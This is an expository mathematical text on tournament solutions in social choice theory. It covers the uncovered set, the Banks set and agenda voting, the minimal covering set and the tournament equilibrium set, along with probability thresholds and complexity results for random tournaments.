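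Their theorems don't apply at p = 0, because the strongest alternative is then certain to beat the weakest, and they leave a proof of that case for future work. The same counting argument seems to work there for the uncovered set. Suppose z is in the middle third of the order. Against any other alternative, even the strongest or the weakest, z has a probability of at least 1/6 of winning and at least 1/6 of losing. So for any x and y, z links x to y (x beats z and z beats y) with probability at least 1/36. There are about n/3 such alternatives, so x fails to reach y within two steps with probability at most about (35/36)^(n/3). Multiplying by the n² pairs still gives a number that tends to zero. The argument works because a tournament with a gradual scale of strength has many moderately strong alternatives that can serve as links.

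A further theorem of Saile and Suksompong decides each contest by a majority vote among a fixed odd number k of voters. Each voter judges every pair independently, so their judgments need not form a ranking, and prefers either alternative with probability at least q. The less popular alternative needs (k+1)/2 votes to win, so its probability of winning is of order q^((k+1)/2). This probability must reach √(log n/n) for the uncovered set to include everything, and q of order (log n/n)^(1/(k+1)) is enough. With 1,000 alternatives and ignoring constants, this threshold for q is 0.08 for one voter and 0.29 for three. Majority voting filters out individual errors, so each of three voters can be much noisier than a single judge before the theorem guarantees that the uncovered set excludes nothing.

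### Paths of three wins or more

The threshold for the uncovered set is roughly √n times the threshold for the top cycle. Manurangsi and Suksompong asked how long the permitted path must be before the threshold drops. They define a k-king as an alternative that reaches every other alternative in at most k wins. The uncovered set consists of the 2-kings, and the top cycle consists of the (n−1)-kings. The table shows how large p must be for every alternative to be a k-king with high probability, ignoring constant factors.

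| Longest path allowed | Condorcet random model | Generalized random model | Value for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | √(log n/n) | √(log n/n) | 0.083 |
| 3 or 4 | log n/n | log n/n | 0.007 |
| 5 | anything larger in order than 1/n | log log n/n is enough | 0.001 and 0.002 |
| 6 or more | anything larger in order than 1/n | anything larger in order than 1/n | 0.001 |

Nearly all of the difference lies between chains of two wins and chains of three. A chain of two wins from x to y requires an alternative that loses to x and beats y, whereas a chain of three requires only that some alternative x beats also beats one that beats y. This fails only if every alternative that beats y also beats every alternative that loses to x. Each member of the winning group must then have more wins within the combined group than any member of the losing group. If the combined group has t members, at most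 t + 1 of the 2^t ways of dividing it meet this condition. Once p is a large enough multiple of log n/n, both groups are big enough that it is extremely unlikely for any pair x and y to produce such a division.

Allowing a fourth win does not lower the threshold further. When p is below 0.1·log n/n, some alternative near the top of the order probably loses only to others near the top, and some alternative near the bottom probably beats only others near the bottom. A path of wins from that bottom alternative to that top one must start with a win over another alternative near the bottom and end with a win by another near the top. That leaves two wins to connect the bottom group to the top group, and with high probability no path that short exists. A fifth win lets the path pass through two alternatives in the middle of the order.

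The proof for six wins under the generalized random model connects alternatives through a hub. Every tournament contains an alternative that beats at least roughly a quarter of the others and loses to at least roughly a quarter. Manurangsi and Suksompong choose such an alternative from the tournament in which every favorite wins. They show that, even after random upsets, it can almost surely reach every other alternative in at most three wins, and every other alternative can reach it in at most three, so any two can connect through it in at most six. They conjecture that five wins have the same threshold in this model, but have not closed the small gap between log log n/n and 1/n.

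### Excluding someone and excluding many

Below the threshold of order √(log n/n), the uncovered set almost always leaves out at least one alternative, but it can still be large. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that if every win probability is at least 50·log n/n, then with high probability at least 90 percent of the alternatives are kings.

Their proof sorts the alternatives by their expected number of wins. Those in the top 90 percent each expect at least 0.045n wins. Each possible intermediate alternative that x beats has a chance of at least 50·log n/n of beating y as well, so the probability that x finds no route to y is at most

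e^(−(50·log n/n)·0.045n) = n^(−2.25).

This is small enough that the sum over all pairs is also small. The alternatives at risk of exclusion are those at the very bottom, which have too few wins to reach the strongest alternatives within two steps.

The number of kings falls sharply only when the upset probability p is a small enough multiple of log n/n. In the Condorcet random model, if p is at most 0.1·log n/n, then with high probability at most √n·log n alternatives are kings. For a million alternatives, this bound is about 1.4 percent. The number is small because at least one of the √n strongest alternatives probably beats every alternative outside that group. An outsider can then be a king only if it beats a member of the group, and few outsiders do.

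The constants in these theorems are far from the best possible. A win probability can't have a lower bound above 1/2, so the condition with 50·log n/n is impossible to meet with fewer than about 650 alternatives. Simulations give a better idea of smaller tournaments. The following averages are for 100 alternatives under the Condorcet random model:

| Upset probability | Share of alternatives that are kings |
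|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.14 | 90% |
| 0.16 | 96% |

With 100 alternatives there are 4,950 contests, so an upset probability of 0.02 means about 99 upsets. The uncovered set then contains about ten alternatives, but the tournament is so close to a ranking that choosing a winner is not very difficult even without it. At 0.10, the uncovered set contains 80 alternatives. Every alternative can then reach every other through a chain of at most three wins, so a rule that allowed three wins instead of two would exclude none of them.

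### Moulin's three conditions

The uncovered set has a special place among tournament solutions because of a theorem that Moulin proved in 1986. It concerns three conditions:

- Condorcet consistency: if there is a Condorcet winner, the rule selects it and nothing else.
- Neutrality: relabeling the alternatives relabels the winners in the same way.
- Expansion: an alternative that the rule selects from each of two lists is also among its selections from the combined list.

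The uncovered set satisfies all three properties. It satisfies expansion because an alternative that reaches everything on each list within two wins also does so on the combined list. Moulin proved that any other rule with these properties selects at least all the uncovered alternatives.

A rule that satisfies Condorcet consistency, neutrality and expansion must select every uncovered alternative. Let x be an uncovered alternative and y any other alternative. If x beats y, Condorcet consistency requires the rule to select x from the pair. If y beats x, some z loses to x and beats y, so the three form a cycle, and neutrality requires the rule to select all of them. Every y therefore appears with x on some list of two or three alternatives from which the rule selects x. Together these lists cover the whole tournament, so by expansion the rule selects x from the whole tournament.

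Fey points out that since the uncovered set includes every alternative in almost all large tournaments, so does every rule that satisfies the three conditions. Saile and Suksompong extend this conclusion to the generalized random model, as long as every win probability is above the √2·√(log n/n) bound.

A more selective rule must violate at least one of the conditions. Neutrality is part of the definition of a tournament solution, and few theorists would pass over a Condorcet winner, so in practice the rule must violate expansion. The Copeland set does so in the six-alternative example. It selects a from the pairs {a, c} and {a, f}, and from the cycles {a, b, d} and {a, b, e}, where each alternative has one win. Together these four sets contain all six alternatives, but from all six the Copeland set selects only b. However, a rule can violate expansion and still rarely exclude alternatives.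 The Banks set satisfies the other two conditions and can be smaller than the uncovered set, so it must violate expansion, yet it also includes every alternative in almost all tournaments.

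## The Banks set: winners under strategic voting on an agenda

Committees and legislatures rarely vote on every pair of alternatives and usually take them in a fixed order, called an agenda. Under an amendment agenda, voters choose between the first two alternatives, then between the winner and the third, and so on. Brandt and colleagues associate this procedure with the Anglo-American legal tradition. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, identified which alternatives can win such a series of votes when voters look ahead. These alternatives, called the Banks set, form a subset of the uncovered set that is sometimes strictly smaller.

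### Voting with foresight

In the six-alternative example, a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. Suppose the five voters consider only these three, in the order a, b, d. Sincere voters, who support whichever alternative they prefer in each vote, choose a over b by three votes to two and then d over a by the same margin. This is a poor result for the two voters with the ranking abcdef, who prefer b to d. If they look ahead, they see that a would lose the second vote to d, while b would win it. The first vote is effectively a choice between d and b, which b wins by four votes to one.

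Theorists call this sophisticated voting. The voters work out the last vote first, then the vote before it, and so on back to the first. The number of possible paths doubles with each alternative, so an agenda of 20 has 524,288 of them. A shortcut is to start a list with the last alternative on the agenda and work toward the front, adding each alternative that beats everything already on the list. The last one added is the outcome. For the agenda a, b, d, the list starts with d. Alternative b is added because it beats d, but a loses to d and is left out, so b wins.

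To see why the shortcut works, let L be the list built from the alternatives still to come, and let t be its latest addition. The current survivor y wins if it beats everything on L, and otherwise t wins. This is clear when only one alternative is left to come. Now suppose another alternative z comes before the others. If z beats everything on L, then z would win if it survived the next vote, whereas either y or t would win if y survived. Since z beats t, y can win only if it beats both z and everything on L. If z does not beat everything on L, then t would win if z survived the next vote, so the outcome is the same as without z.

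The order of the agenda matters under both kinds of voting, but in different ways, as these agendas for the full example show.

| Agenda | Sincere outcome | Sophisticated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e, f | d | b |
| d, e, a, b, c, f | b | a |
| f, e, d, c, b, a | a | d |
| f, d, c, b, a, e | e | b |

Sincere voting favors late positions because the last alternative needs to win only one vote, as e does in the fourth agenda. With foresighted voters, the last alternative wins only if no other alternative is added to the list, so it must be a Condorcet winner.

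### From agendas to chains

The list built by the shortcut is always a chain, since each new member beats all the earlier ones. The Banks set contains the alternatives at the top of a maximal chain, which is a chain to which nothing can be added. Fey uses an equivalent test that is easier to apply. An alternative x is in the Banks set exactly when the alternatives it beats include a chain H such that every alternative that beats x loses to some member of H.

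If x is at the top of a maximal chain, the rest of that chain serves as H. No alternative beats x and every member of H, because it could then be added at the top and the chain would not be maximal. Conversely, given such an H, we can put x on top of it and keep adding alternatives until no more fit. None of them can go above x, because it would have to beat x and every member of H. So x is at the top of a maximal chain.

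The Banks set is exactly the set of alternatives that some amendment agenda can produce when voters are foresighted. If x passes the test with a set H, it wins under the agenda that places all the other alternatives first, then x, then the members of H from top to bottom. When the list is built from the end of the agenda, the members of H join one by one, followed by x. No other alternative can join, because each loses either to x or to a member of H. Conversely, the outcome of any agenda passes the test, with the rest of the list as H.

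The six-alternative example has three maximal chains. Listed from top to bottom, they are (a, b, c, f), (b, c, d, e, f) and (d, e, a, f). The Banks set is therefore {a, b, d}, the same as the uncovered set. Alternative c is excluded because b covers it, meaning that b beats c and everything that c beats.

Finding one member of the Banks set is easy. Brandt and colleagues describe a method due to Hudry that goes through the alternatives in any order and adds each one that beats all those added before it. The last one added is in the Banks set. The agenda shortcut uses the same steps, which check each pairwise result at most once. In alphabetical order, the method adds a, skips b and c, adds d, and skips e and f, so it finds d.

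The method can also describe a committee that considers proposals in order and adopts one only if it beats the current choice and every earlier choice. In *Cycle avoiding trajectories*, Miller, Grofman and Feld, who suggested the name "Banks set", describe sincere and sophisticated voting as mirror images, with sincere voting embodying "memory" and sophisticated voting "foresight".

### Where the Banks set and the uncovered set part

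An uncovered alternative x must have an answer to each alternative that beats it, meaning something that loses to x and beats the rival. Membership in the Banks set also requires that these answers form a chain. Brandt and colleagues give a tournament on seven alternatives in which this extra condition matters:

| Alternative | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, d, f, g | c, e |
| b | c, d, e, g | a, f |
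| c | a, d, e, f | b, g |
| d | e, f, g | a, b, c |
| e | a, f | b, c, d, g |
| f | b, g | a, c, d, e |
| g | c, e | a, b, d, f |

Alternative d loses to a, b and c. Among the alternatives it beats, only e beats a, only f beats b, and only g beats c. This makes d uncovered, but it also means that H would have to contain e, f and g. That is impossible because they form a cycle, in which e beats f, f beats g, and g beats e. The uncovered set is therefore {a, b, c, d}, while the Banks set is {a, b, c}. No order of the agenda makes d win if the voters are foresighted.

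The uncovered set and the Banks set are the same when there are fewer than seven alternatives. Any two alternatives form a chain, so an uncovered alternative x can be outside the Banks set only if it needs at least three answers. This requires at least three alternatives that beat x and at least three that x beats, which makes at least seven including x.

The example also shows that the Banks set violates Moulin's expansion condition. When the alternatives are a, b, d, e and f, d is in the Banks set because it heads the chain d, e, f, and a and b each lose to at least one of e and f. It is also in the Banks set of the cycle c, d, g. These two subsets together cover all seven alternatives, yet d is not in the Banks set of the whole tournament. An agenda setter who can leave out c can therefore get d elected, even though no order of all seven alternatives would elect it.

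### Why testing a given alternative is hard

Hudry's method finds a member of the Banks set but doesn't let the user choose which one. Woeginger proved in 2003 that deciding whether a given alternative belongs to the set is NP-complete. A chain H that passes the test is easy to check once found, but a tournament can contain an enormous number of chains, and no known method avoids a long search in every case.

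Brandt and colleagues give a proof that turns 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a tournament. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and a solution assigns true or false to each letter so that every clause contains at least one true statement. The tournament has an alternative for each statement in each clause, and an alternative d that beats all of them. Each clause also has a blocker, an alternative that beats d. Among the alternatives that d beats, the blocker loses only to the three statements of its own clause. H must therefore contain at least one statement from every clause, so that some member of H beats each blocker.

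The chain H must also be unable to contain contradictory statements, such as p from one clause and "not p" from another. Statements in earlier clauses beat those in later ones, except that an earlier statement loses to its own negation. A separator between each pair of consecutive clauses loses to all earlier statements and beats all later ones. Each separator has its own blocker, so H must contain every separator too. If H contained both p and a later "not p", then p would beat a separator between them, the separator would beat "not p", and "not p" would beat p. These three would form a cycle, so H would not be a chain.

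A suitable H therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with m clauses gives a tournament on only 6m − 1 alternatives, so a fast test for membership in the Banks set would solve 3SAT quickly. Brandt and colleagues add that the problem remains NP-complete even for tournaments that come from five voters.

These hard cases are carefully constructed. In a large tournament decided by fair coins, the answer is almost always yes.

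### Fey's proof

Fey proved in 2008 that the Banks set almost always includes every alternative. The proof bounds the probability that a given alternative x fails the membership test, then adds up these probabilities over all the alternatives. Suppose there are 1,025 alternatives, and x wins 512 of its 1,024 contests and loses the other 512.

The first step is to find many chains among the 512 alternatives that x beats. Some alternative in this group beats at least 256 of the others. One of those 256 beats at least 128 of the rest, and the halving continues down to a single alternative. This argument, which Fey takes from Moon, gives a chain of ten. Fey sets aside nine of its members and looks for another chain among the alternatives that remain. As long as at least 256 are left, the same argument gives a chain of nine. Removing 28 such chains uses only 252 of the 512 alternatives, so there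 are at least 28 chains of nine with no members in common.

Next comes the chance that one of these chains passes the test. An alternative that beats x also beats all nine members of a given chain with probability 1/2⁹, or 1/512. The chain passes if none of the 512 alternatives that beat x does this, which has probability

(1 − 1/512)^512 ≈ 0.37.

Each chain therefore fails with probability about 0.63. The search for chains used only the contests among the alternatives that x beats, while the test uses the contests between those alternatives and the ones that beat x, so choosing the chains does not affect these probabilities. The chains share no members, so their tests depend on different coin tosses and are independent. The probability that all 28 fail is about 0.63²⁸, or less than 3 in a million.

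One passing chain is enough to put x in the Banks set, so the probability that x is left out is at most this. If every alternative had an even record, the expected number left out would be at most 1,025 times this bound, or about 0.003. By the first-moment method, the probability that the Banks set leaves out any alternative would also be at most about 0.003.

In a random tournament, alternatives differ in their number of wins. One with fewer wins has fewer chains to use and more rivals that some member of its chain must beat. With 1,025 alternatives, the number of wins has a standard deviation of 16. Averaging over this spread and counting every chain of nine that the halving argument guarantees raises the bound only to about 0.004.

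For general n, Fey first shows that x is extremely unlikely to lose far more than half its contests. For any fixed c between 0 and 1/2, the probability that x loses more than a share 1/2 + c of them is less than e^(−2(n−1)c²). If x loses no more than that, it beats at least a fixed share of the alternatives. Among those it beats, there are on the order of n/log n disjoint chains, each with about log₂ n members. Each chain fails with probability below some constant d < 1, so the probability that they all fail is at most d raised to a power of order n/log n. This probability and the probability of so many losses both tend to zero, even when multiplied by n.

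A given rival beats every member of a chain of about log₂ n alternatives with probability around 1/n, so the expected number of rivals that do so stays bounded. If the chains were half as long, that number would be of order √n, and some rival would almost always beat the whole chain. Much longer chains would be harder to beat, but the halving argument does not guarantee that they exist.

This makes the proof's bound weak in smaller tournaments. With 500 alternatives, the same calculation gives a bound of nearly one half, and with 100 it gives no information. The Banks set probably includes every alternative in much smaller tournaments than the proof can show. In a tournament of 50 alternatives where x has 25 wins and 24 losses, the alternatives x beats form about 6,200 chains of five on average, and about 2,900 of these pass the test. The proof ignores almost all of these chains because they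 overlap, though a high average does not prove that at least one chain nearly always passes.

As with the uncovered set, applying the rule again to its own winners does not help. In specially built tournaments, though, the Banks set can be small enough to share no member with the bipartisan set. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) gives an example with 36 alternatives. Fey also points out that the theorem does not hold for every rule, since the Copeland set almost never includes every alternative.

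### The power to set the order

Under sincere voting, a setter who chooses the order of an amendment agenda can obtain any alternative in the top cycle. The setter lists the alternatives outside the top cycle first, then the top cycle's members, ordered so that each beats the one before it and the setter's choice comes last. Such an order exists because a cycle of wins runs through all the members. In the six-alternative example, the agenda f, d, c, b, a, e leads to e in this way.

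In the example, the agenda setter can obtain any of five alternatives when voters are sincere, but only three when they are strategic. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a considerable literature that fits this pattern, giving the setter near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones. In almost all large random tournaments, however, the top cycle and the Banks set both include every alternative, so the setter can obtain any of them even if all the voters are strategic.

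The setter also has to find a suitable order, and can do so using the method in Fey's proof, despite the problem's NP-completeness. The setter builds the disjoint chains by repeated halving and tests them one by one. With 1,025 alternatives, each chain works with probability 0.37, so the setter needs to try fewer than three on average. The setter then puts the favored alternative just ahead of the working chain in the agenda.

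This assumes that voters know how every majority vote would go and reason back correctly from the final vote, which may be a thousand votes away. Brandt and colleagues note that agenda results of this kind require common knowledge of everyone's preferences. The setter needs the same information. If voters are sincere or look only a few votes ahead, the Banks set no longer describes what the setter can achieve.

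The outcome also depends on the type of agenda. Under the successive procedure, which Brandt and colleagues associate with civil-law countries, voters accept or reject one alternative at a time, and the first to win a majority is the final decision. Even if voters are foresighted, any member of the top cycle can win, depending on the order. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* observes that actual agendas, notably in the US Congress, often are not amendment agendas. When all the types allowed by common parliamentary practice are available, agendas influence the outcome more, even with strategic voting. The restriction to amendment agendas therefore makes Fey's theorem a stronger result about agenda power, because the theorem already lets the setter get any alternative chosen under a procedure that should limit this power.

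The outcome may be no easier to predict without a single agenda setter. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton study agendas that form in equilibrium and find that under amendment voting the possible outcomes again correspond to the Banks set. They obtain precise predictions in several settings, but a tournament decided by fair coin flips lacks the structure of those settings, so in a large one their result usually rules out no alternatives. Fey conjectures that the theorem also holds when voters have random rankings.

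### Choosing a knockout bracket

The organizer of a knockout competition has a similar power if they know the result of every possible match and can choose the bracket. The bracket may match a strong entrant early with one of the few that beat it, or give a weak entrant only opponents it can beat. Deciding whether a given entrant can win under some bracket is NP-hard in general, but in random tournaments the answer is again usually yes.

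Manurangsi and Suksompong prove this for unequal win probabilities. Under the generalized random model, if every entrant has at least a 100·log n/n chance of winning each match, then with high probability every entrant can win some bracket. They assume the number of entrants, n, is a power of two, so nobody needs a bye. Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams had earlier established a threshold of order log n/n under the Condorcet random model, but needed probabilities of order √(log n/n) under the generalized one.

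The proof builds a bracket for an entrant x backward from the final. In a bracket of eight, x first meets y₁, then the winner of a group of two, then the winner of a group of four. The organizer needs opponents y₁, y₂ and y₃ that x beats and that can each win their own group. With n entrants there are log₂ n such groups, of sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n/2. Manurangsi and Suksompong choose opponents for x that each beat at least 40 percent of the field. They fill each group except the three largest with entrants that its chosen opponent beats, so that opponent wins the group.

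In the three largest groups, the chosen opponent cannot beat everyone. But for each rival that beats it, the group has many members that lose to it but beat that rival. Vassilevska Williams showed that if there are always at least as many such members as there are rounds, a bracket exists in which they eliminate every rival that beats the chosen opponent. An organizer could construct this bracket quickly enough to use it.

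The threshold cannot be of lower order than log n/n. An entrant needs log₂ n wins to take the title, and if p is much smaller than log n/n, the weakest entrant under the Condorcet random model will not beat that many others. The constant of 100 is much less tight. With 1,024 entrants, the condition with 100·log n/n cannot be met, because every win probability would have to exceed one half. The smallest power of two at which it can hold is 2,048, where the required probability is 0.37.

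### Unequal strengths and the Banks set

No comparable theorem seems to exist for the Banks set when the win probabilities are unequal. Saile and Suksompong left the question open in 2018. They thought Fey's approach might extend to probabilities in a fixed range, but were unsure whether it would work if the range could widen as n grows. Later papers that use Fey's theorem still apply it to tournaments in which each result is a fair coin flip. One of them, *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020), studies how many results would have to change before an alternative gained or lost its place among the winners.

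Under the Condorcet random model, the uncovered set almost always leaves out at least one alternative if the upset probability p is at most 0.6·√(log n/n). The Banks set is contained in the uncovered set, so it must leave out the same alternatives. It therefore starts to exclude alternatives at a value of p at least as high as the uncovered set does, and much higher than the value at which an organizer loses the power to make any entrant they choose win a knockout.

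Even for a fixed p, Fey's proof would need a change. In the earlier example with 1,025 alternatives, if p is 0.3, the worst case is that each of the 512 rivals that beat x is the favorite against every member of a chain of nine. A rival then beats the whole chain with probability 0.7⁹, or about 0.04, so we expect about 20 rivals to do so. The probability that none does is less than one in a billion, and even with 28 chains to try, the chance of finding one that no rival beats entirely is negligible.

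Longer chains could solve this problem. Against a chain of 20, a rival with a 70 percent chance in each contest beats every member with probability 0.0008, so the chain passes the test with probability about 0.66. The halving argument does not guarantee chains this long, but there should be many of them under the Condorcet random model. Among 512 alternatives with p = 0.3, the expected number of chains of 20 that follow the order of strength is more than a million. A proof would still have to show that enough of them are disjoint, and under the generalized random model it could not use an order of strength to find them.

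## The minimal covering set and the tournament equilibrium set

Membership in the uncovered set or the Banks set depends on how an alternative compares with all the others, including the losers, which can give odd results. In the five-alternative tournament that illustrated repeated exclusion, alternative 3 stays in the uncovered set only because it beats 5, which 1 covers. In 1988 Dutta proposed testing each outsider against only the winners.

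### Covering sets

A set S of alternatives is a covering set if, for every alternative x outside S, some member of S covers x within the set formed by adding x to S. This gives a reason to leave x out. The set of all alternatives is always a covering set, because no alternatives lie outside it.

Dutta proved that any two covering sets have at least one alternative in common. Brandt shows that their intersection is then also a covering set. So one covering set, called the minimal covering set, is contained in all the others.

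In the six-alternative example, the minimal covering set is {a, b, d}. Alternative b covers c, d covers e, and a, b and d all cover f. These relations hold in the full tournament, so they also hold when other alternatives are removed. No proper subset of {a, b, d} is a covering set. The three form a cycle, so adding the third alternative to any two completes the cycle, and no alternative in a cycle of three covers another. A single alternative is not enough, because it cannot cover the one that beats it. In the five-alternative tournament, the minimal covering set is {1, 2, 4}. When 3 is added to this set without 5, it beats only 4, and 2 covers it.

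Like the top cycle, the minimal covering set is monotonic, and its winners stay the same when losers are deleted or the results among them change. The uncovered set and the Banks set are also monotonic but lack the other two properties. The minimal covering set also satisfies the stability axiom. Laslier wrote in 1997 that nobody had published an algorithm for finding it in large tournaments. Brandt and Fischer gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 2008.

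Like the Banks set, the minimal covering set lies inside the uncovered set, but neither always contains the other. Seedig found by exhaustive search that ten is the smallest number of alternatives at which each can contain an alternative the other lacks. Fey's theorem about the Banks set therefore doesn't determine the size of the minimal covering set. Fey conjectured that the minimal covering set also includes every alternative in almost all tournaments, and Scott and Fey proved it in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments* (2010).

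### Why large tournaments have no smaller covering set

For the uncovered set, it was enough to check that no alternative covers another, but that is not enough here. Every alternative outside a smaller set S may be covered when it is added to S, even if nothing covers it in the full tournament, where it has more alternatives through which to reach its rivals. The proof therefore has to show that none of the 2ⁿ − 2 nonempty proper subsets is a covering set. Scott and Fey sort these subsets by how hard they are to dominate.

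A dominating set is a group of alternatives such that every alternative outside the group loses to at least one member. In the six-alternative example, {a, b} is a dominating set because b beats c, d, e and f. No single alternative forms a dominating set, because the example has no Condorcet winner.

Every tournament on n alternatives has a dominating set with at most log₂(n + 1) members. Some alternative beats at least half of the others, because the average alternative wins half its contests. Adding it to the set and removing everything it beats leaves at most (n − 1)/2 alternatives, and the same step applies to them. With 1,023 alternatives, at most 511 remain after one step, at most 255 after two, and none after ten.

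In almost all tournaments, a dominating set needs more than half of log₂ n members. A group of k alternatives is dominating if no outsider beats all of them. A given outsider does so with probability 2^(−k). When k is half of log₂ n, this is 1/√n, so about √n outsiders do so on average. The chance that none do is roughly e^(−√n), which is so small that a dominating group is unlikely to exist even among as many as n^k possible groups. With 1,024 alternatives, there are about nine trillion groups of five, but on average only 0.08 of them are dominating. So at least about 92 percent of tournaments of this size need a dominating set of six or more.

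These bounds matter because a set that is easier to dominate than the whole tournament cannot be a covering set. Suppose a small group R within S dominates S but is too small to dominate the whole tournament. Then some alternative y beats every member of R. It cannot belong to S, because every member of S outside R loses to something in R. When y is added to S, it reaches each member of R in one win and the rest of S in at most two, by going through R. Nothing in S therefore covers y, so S is not a covering set.

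The remaining candidates are at least as hard to dominate as the whole tournament, so each needs more than ½ log₂ n dominators. By the halving argument, such a set S must have more than √n − 1 members. Each member x must also lose to many others in S. Adding x to a dominating set for the members of S that beat x gives a dominating set for all of S. The members that beat x are therefore also hard to dominate, and the halving argument shows that there are more than √n/2 − 1 of them. Scott and Fey round this down to √n/3, which is valid for n ≥ 36.

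For x to cover an outsider y, x must beat everything in S that y beats, so y must lose to every member of S that beats x. That requires at least √n/3 fair coins to fall the same way, which has probability at most 2^(−√n/3). There are fewer than n choices of x, so the probability that anything in S covers y is at most n·2^(−√n/3).

Different outsiders' contests with S depend on different coins, and none of those coins affects the results within S. If S leaves out i alternatives, the probability that it covers all of them is therefore at most the i-th power of this bound. There are at most nⁱ ways to choose which i alternatives to leave out, so the expected number of covering sets that leave out exactly i is at most

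(n² · 2^(−√n/3))ⁱ.

The expression in brackets tends to zero because √n grows faster than log n. The sum over all i then tends to zero too. By the first-moment method, almost all tournaments therefore have no proper covering set.

With these constants, the bound is about 0.009 for 10,000 alternatives and is uninformative below about 6,000. The largest term in the sum, i = 1, is for sets that omit one alternative. Such a set is a covering set exactly when another alternative covers the omitted one in the full tournament. The calculation for the uncovered set already bounds the probability of this event much more tightly.

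Scott and Fey consider only tournaments decided by fair coin flips, but the same steps work under the generalized random model if the lowest win probability p stays fixed. If p is 0.3, an outsider beats all k alternatives in a given group with probability at least 0.3^k, and in almost every tournament a dominating set has more than about 0.29·log₂ n members. In each remaining candidate set, every member loses to at least about n^0.29/2 others. An outsider loses to all of those with probability at most 0.7 raised to that number, which falls faster than any power of n.

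If p shrinks with n, the minimal covering set, like the Banks set, starts to exclude alternatives at least as early as the uncovered set does. The exact threshold for the minimal covering set seems to be unknown.

### Which defeats count

Schwartz's tournament equilibrium set (TEQ), introduced in 1990, is based on the idea that some defeats matter less than others. When TEQ is applied only to the alternatives that beat y, it selects what Dickey and Terzoglou (2026) call y's "serious challengers" in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*. A nonempty set is retentive if it contains the serious challengers of each of its members. TEQ selects every alternative that belongs to a minimal retentive set, meaning one with no smaller retentive set inside it.

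The definition is recursive but not circular, because the alternatives that beat y never include y. Each step therefore applies TEQ to a smaller tournament, until at most one alternative is left. The six-alternative example works out as follows.

| Alternative | Loses to | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| a | d, e | d |
| b | a | a |
| c | a, b | a |
| d | b, c | b |
| e | b, c, d | b |
| f | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, d |

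Alternatives d and e both beat a, but d also beats e, so a retentive set that contains a must contain d but need not contain e. A retentive set that contains d must also contain b, and one that contains b must also contain a. The set {a, b, d} is therefore retentive, and none of its nonempty proper subsets is. Any retentive set that contains c, e or f must also contain a, b and d, so {a, b, d} is the only minimal retentive set and TEQ selects it.

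Schwartz proved that TEQ lies inside the Banks set, and used the five-alternative tournament above to show that TEQ can be smaller. In that tournament, the Banks set is {1, 2, 3, 4}, but TEQ is {1, 2, 4}. Alternative 3 beats 4, but 2 beats both, so 2 is the only serious challenger to 4. The smallest tournaments in which TEQ differs from the minimal covering set have eight alternatives.

The definition also has mathematical appeal. One can start with any rule, use it to pick each alternative's serious challengers, and form a new rule from the minimal sets that contain the serious challengers of all their members. Brandt, Brill and colleagues prove in *Minimal Retentive Sets in Tournaments* that repeating this operation leads to TEQ from any starting rule. If the starting rule selects everything, the first round gives the top cycle. Dickey and Terzoglou report that n/2 rounds are always enough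 for n alternatives.

Dickey and Terzoglou proved that checking whether a given alternative belongs to TEQ is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are different. If they are, checking membership is harder for TEQ than for the Banks set, and membership in TEQ has no short proof in general, whereas a single chain proves membership in the Banks set.

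### How large is the tournament equilibrium set?

Scott and Fey thought their theorem might also hold for TEQ. They cited computer experiments from *A Computational Analysis of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* (Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, 2009). According to Scott and Fey, TEQ almost always selected every alternative in the large uniform random tournaments tested. The manuscript, however, reports running times and no winner-set sizes.

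The experiments compared two programs. One followed the recursive definition directly. The other started with the alternatives that had the most wins and kept adding serious challengers until no new ones appeared. The table gives average running times for ten tournaments of each kind, measured without using stored results for small tournaments.

| Alternatives | Fair coins, direct | Fair coins, faster | p = 0.2, direct | p = 0.2, faster |
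|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.65 s | 0.19 s | 19 s | 0.02 s |
| 100 | 50 s | 9 s | 15,981 s | 3 s |
| 150 | 1,088 s | 196 s | over 24 hours | 720 s |
| 200 | 10,525 s | 1,910 s | over 24 hours | 44,454 s |

The faster program saves time by skipping alternatives once it has found a retentive set. With 100 alternatives, it was about five times as fast under fair coins and about five thousand times as fast under the Condorcet random model with p = 0.2. This suggests that TEQ excludes far fewer alternatives under fair coins, but the evidence is weak because part of the saving comes from the many small tournaments inside the recursion, where TEQ can exclude alternatives even if it excludes none at the top level.

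The manuscript's only comment on size is that uniform random tournaments are "almost" regular, and that most rules almost always select everything in regular tournaments, where all alternatives have the same number of wins. This argument is not very convincing for TEQ, because TEQ is one of only three rules, of the twelve that Seedig compares, known to exclude alternatives from some regular tournaments. The Banks set is another, but Fey's theorem shows that it still includes everything in almost all large tournaments, so the manuscript's conclusion may be right for TEQ too.

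No theorem on the size of TEQ seems to have appeared since. Saile and Suksompong's overview of results on large random tournaments lists none, and Dickey and Terzoglou's paper is about computation. The theorems on the Banks set and the minimal covering set don't settle the size of TEQ, because a rule can select far fewer alternatives than a rule that contains it. For example, the bipartisan set lies inside the minimal covering set but keeps only about half of the alternatives on average.

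A simple induction on n, using TEQ's recursive definition, does not prove that TEQ almost always selects every alternative. When fair coins decide the comparisons, the alternatives that beat a given y form a random tournament of about half the size. If TEQ selected all of them for every y, the relation that defines TEQ would include every defeat, and TEQ would equal the top cycle, which almost always includes every alternative. But there are n choices of y, so the bound on the chance that TEQ excludes an alternative is roughly n times the same chance with n/2 alternatives. This bound gets worse with every doubling of n, so the induction fails. A successful proof would have to allow TEQ to exclude some of the alternatives that beat y.

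### The fall of Schwartz's conjecture

Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has only one minimal retentive set. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, and later Houy, showed that the conjecture is equivalent to TEQ being monotonic and to TEQ having several other standard properties. Had the conjecture been true, TEQ would also have been contained in the minimal covering set.

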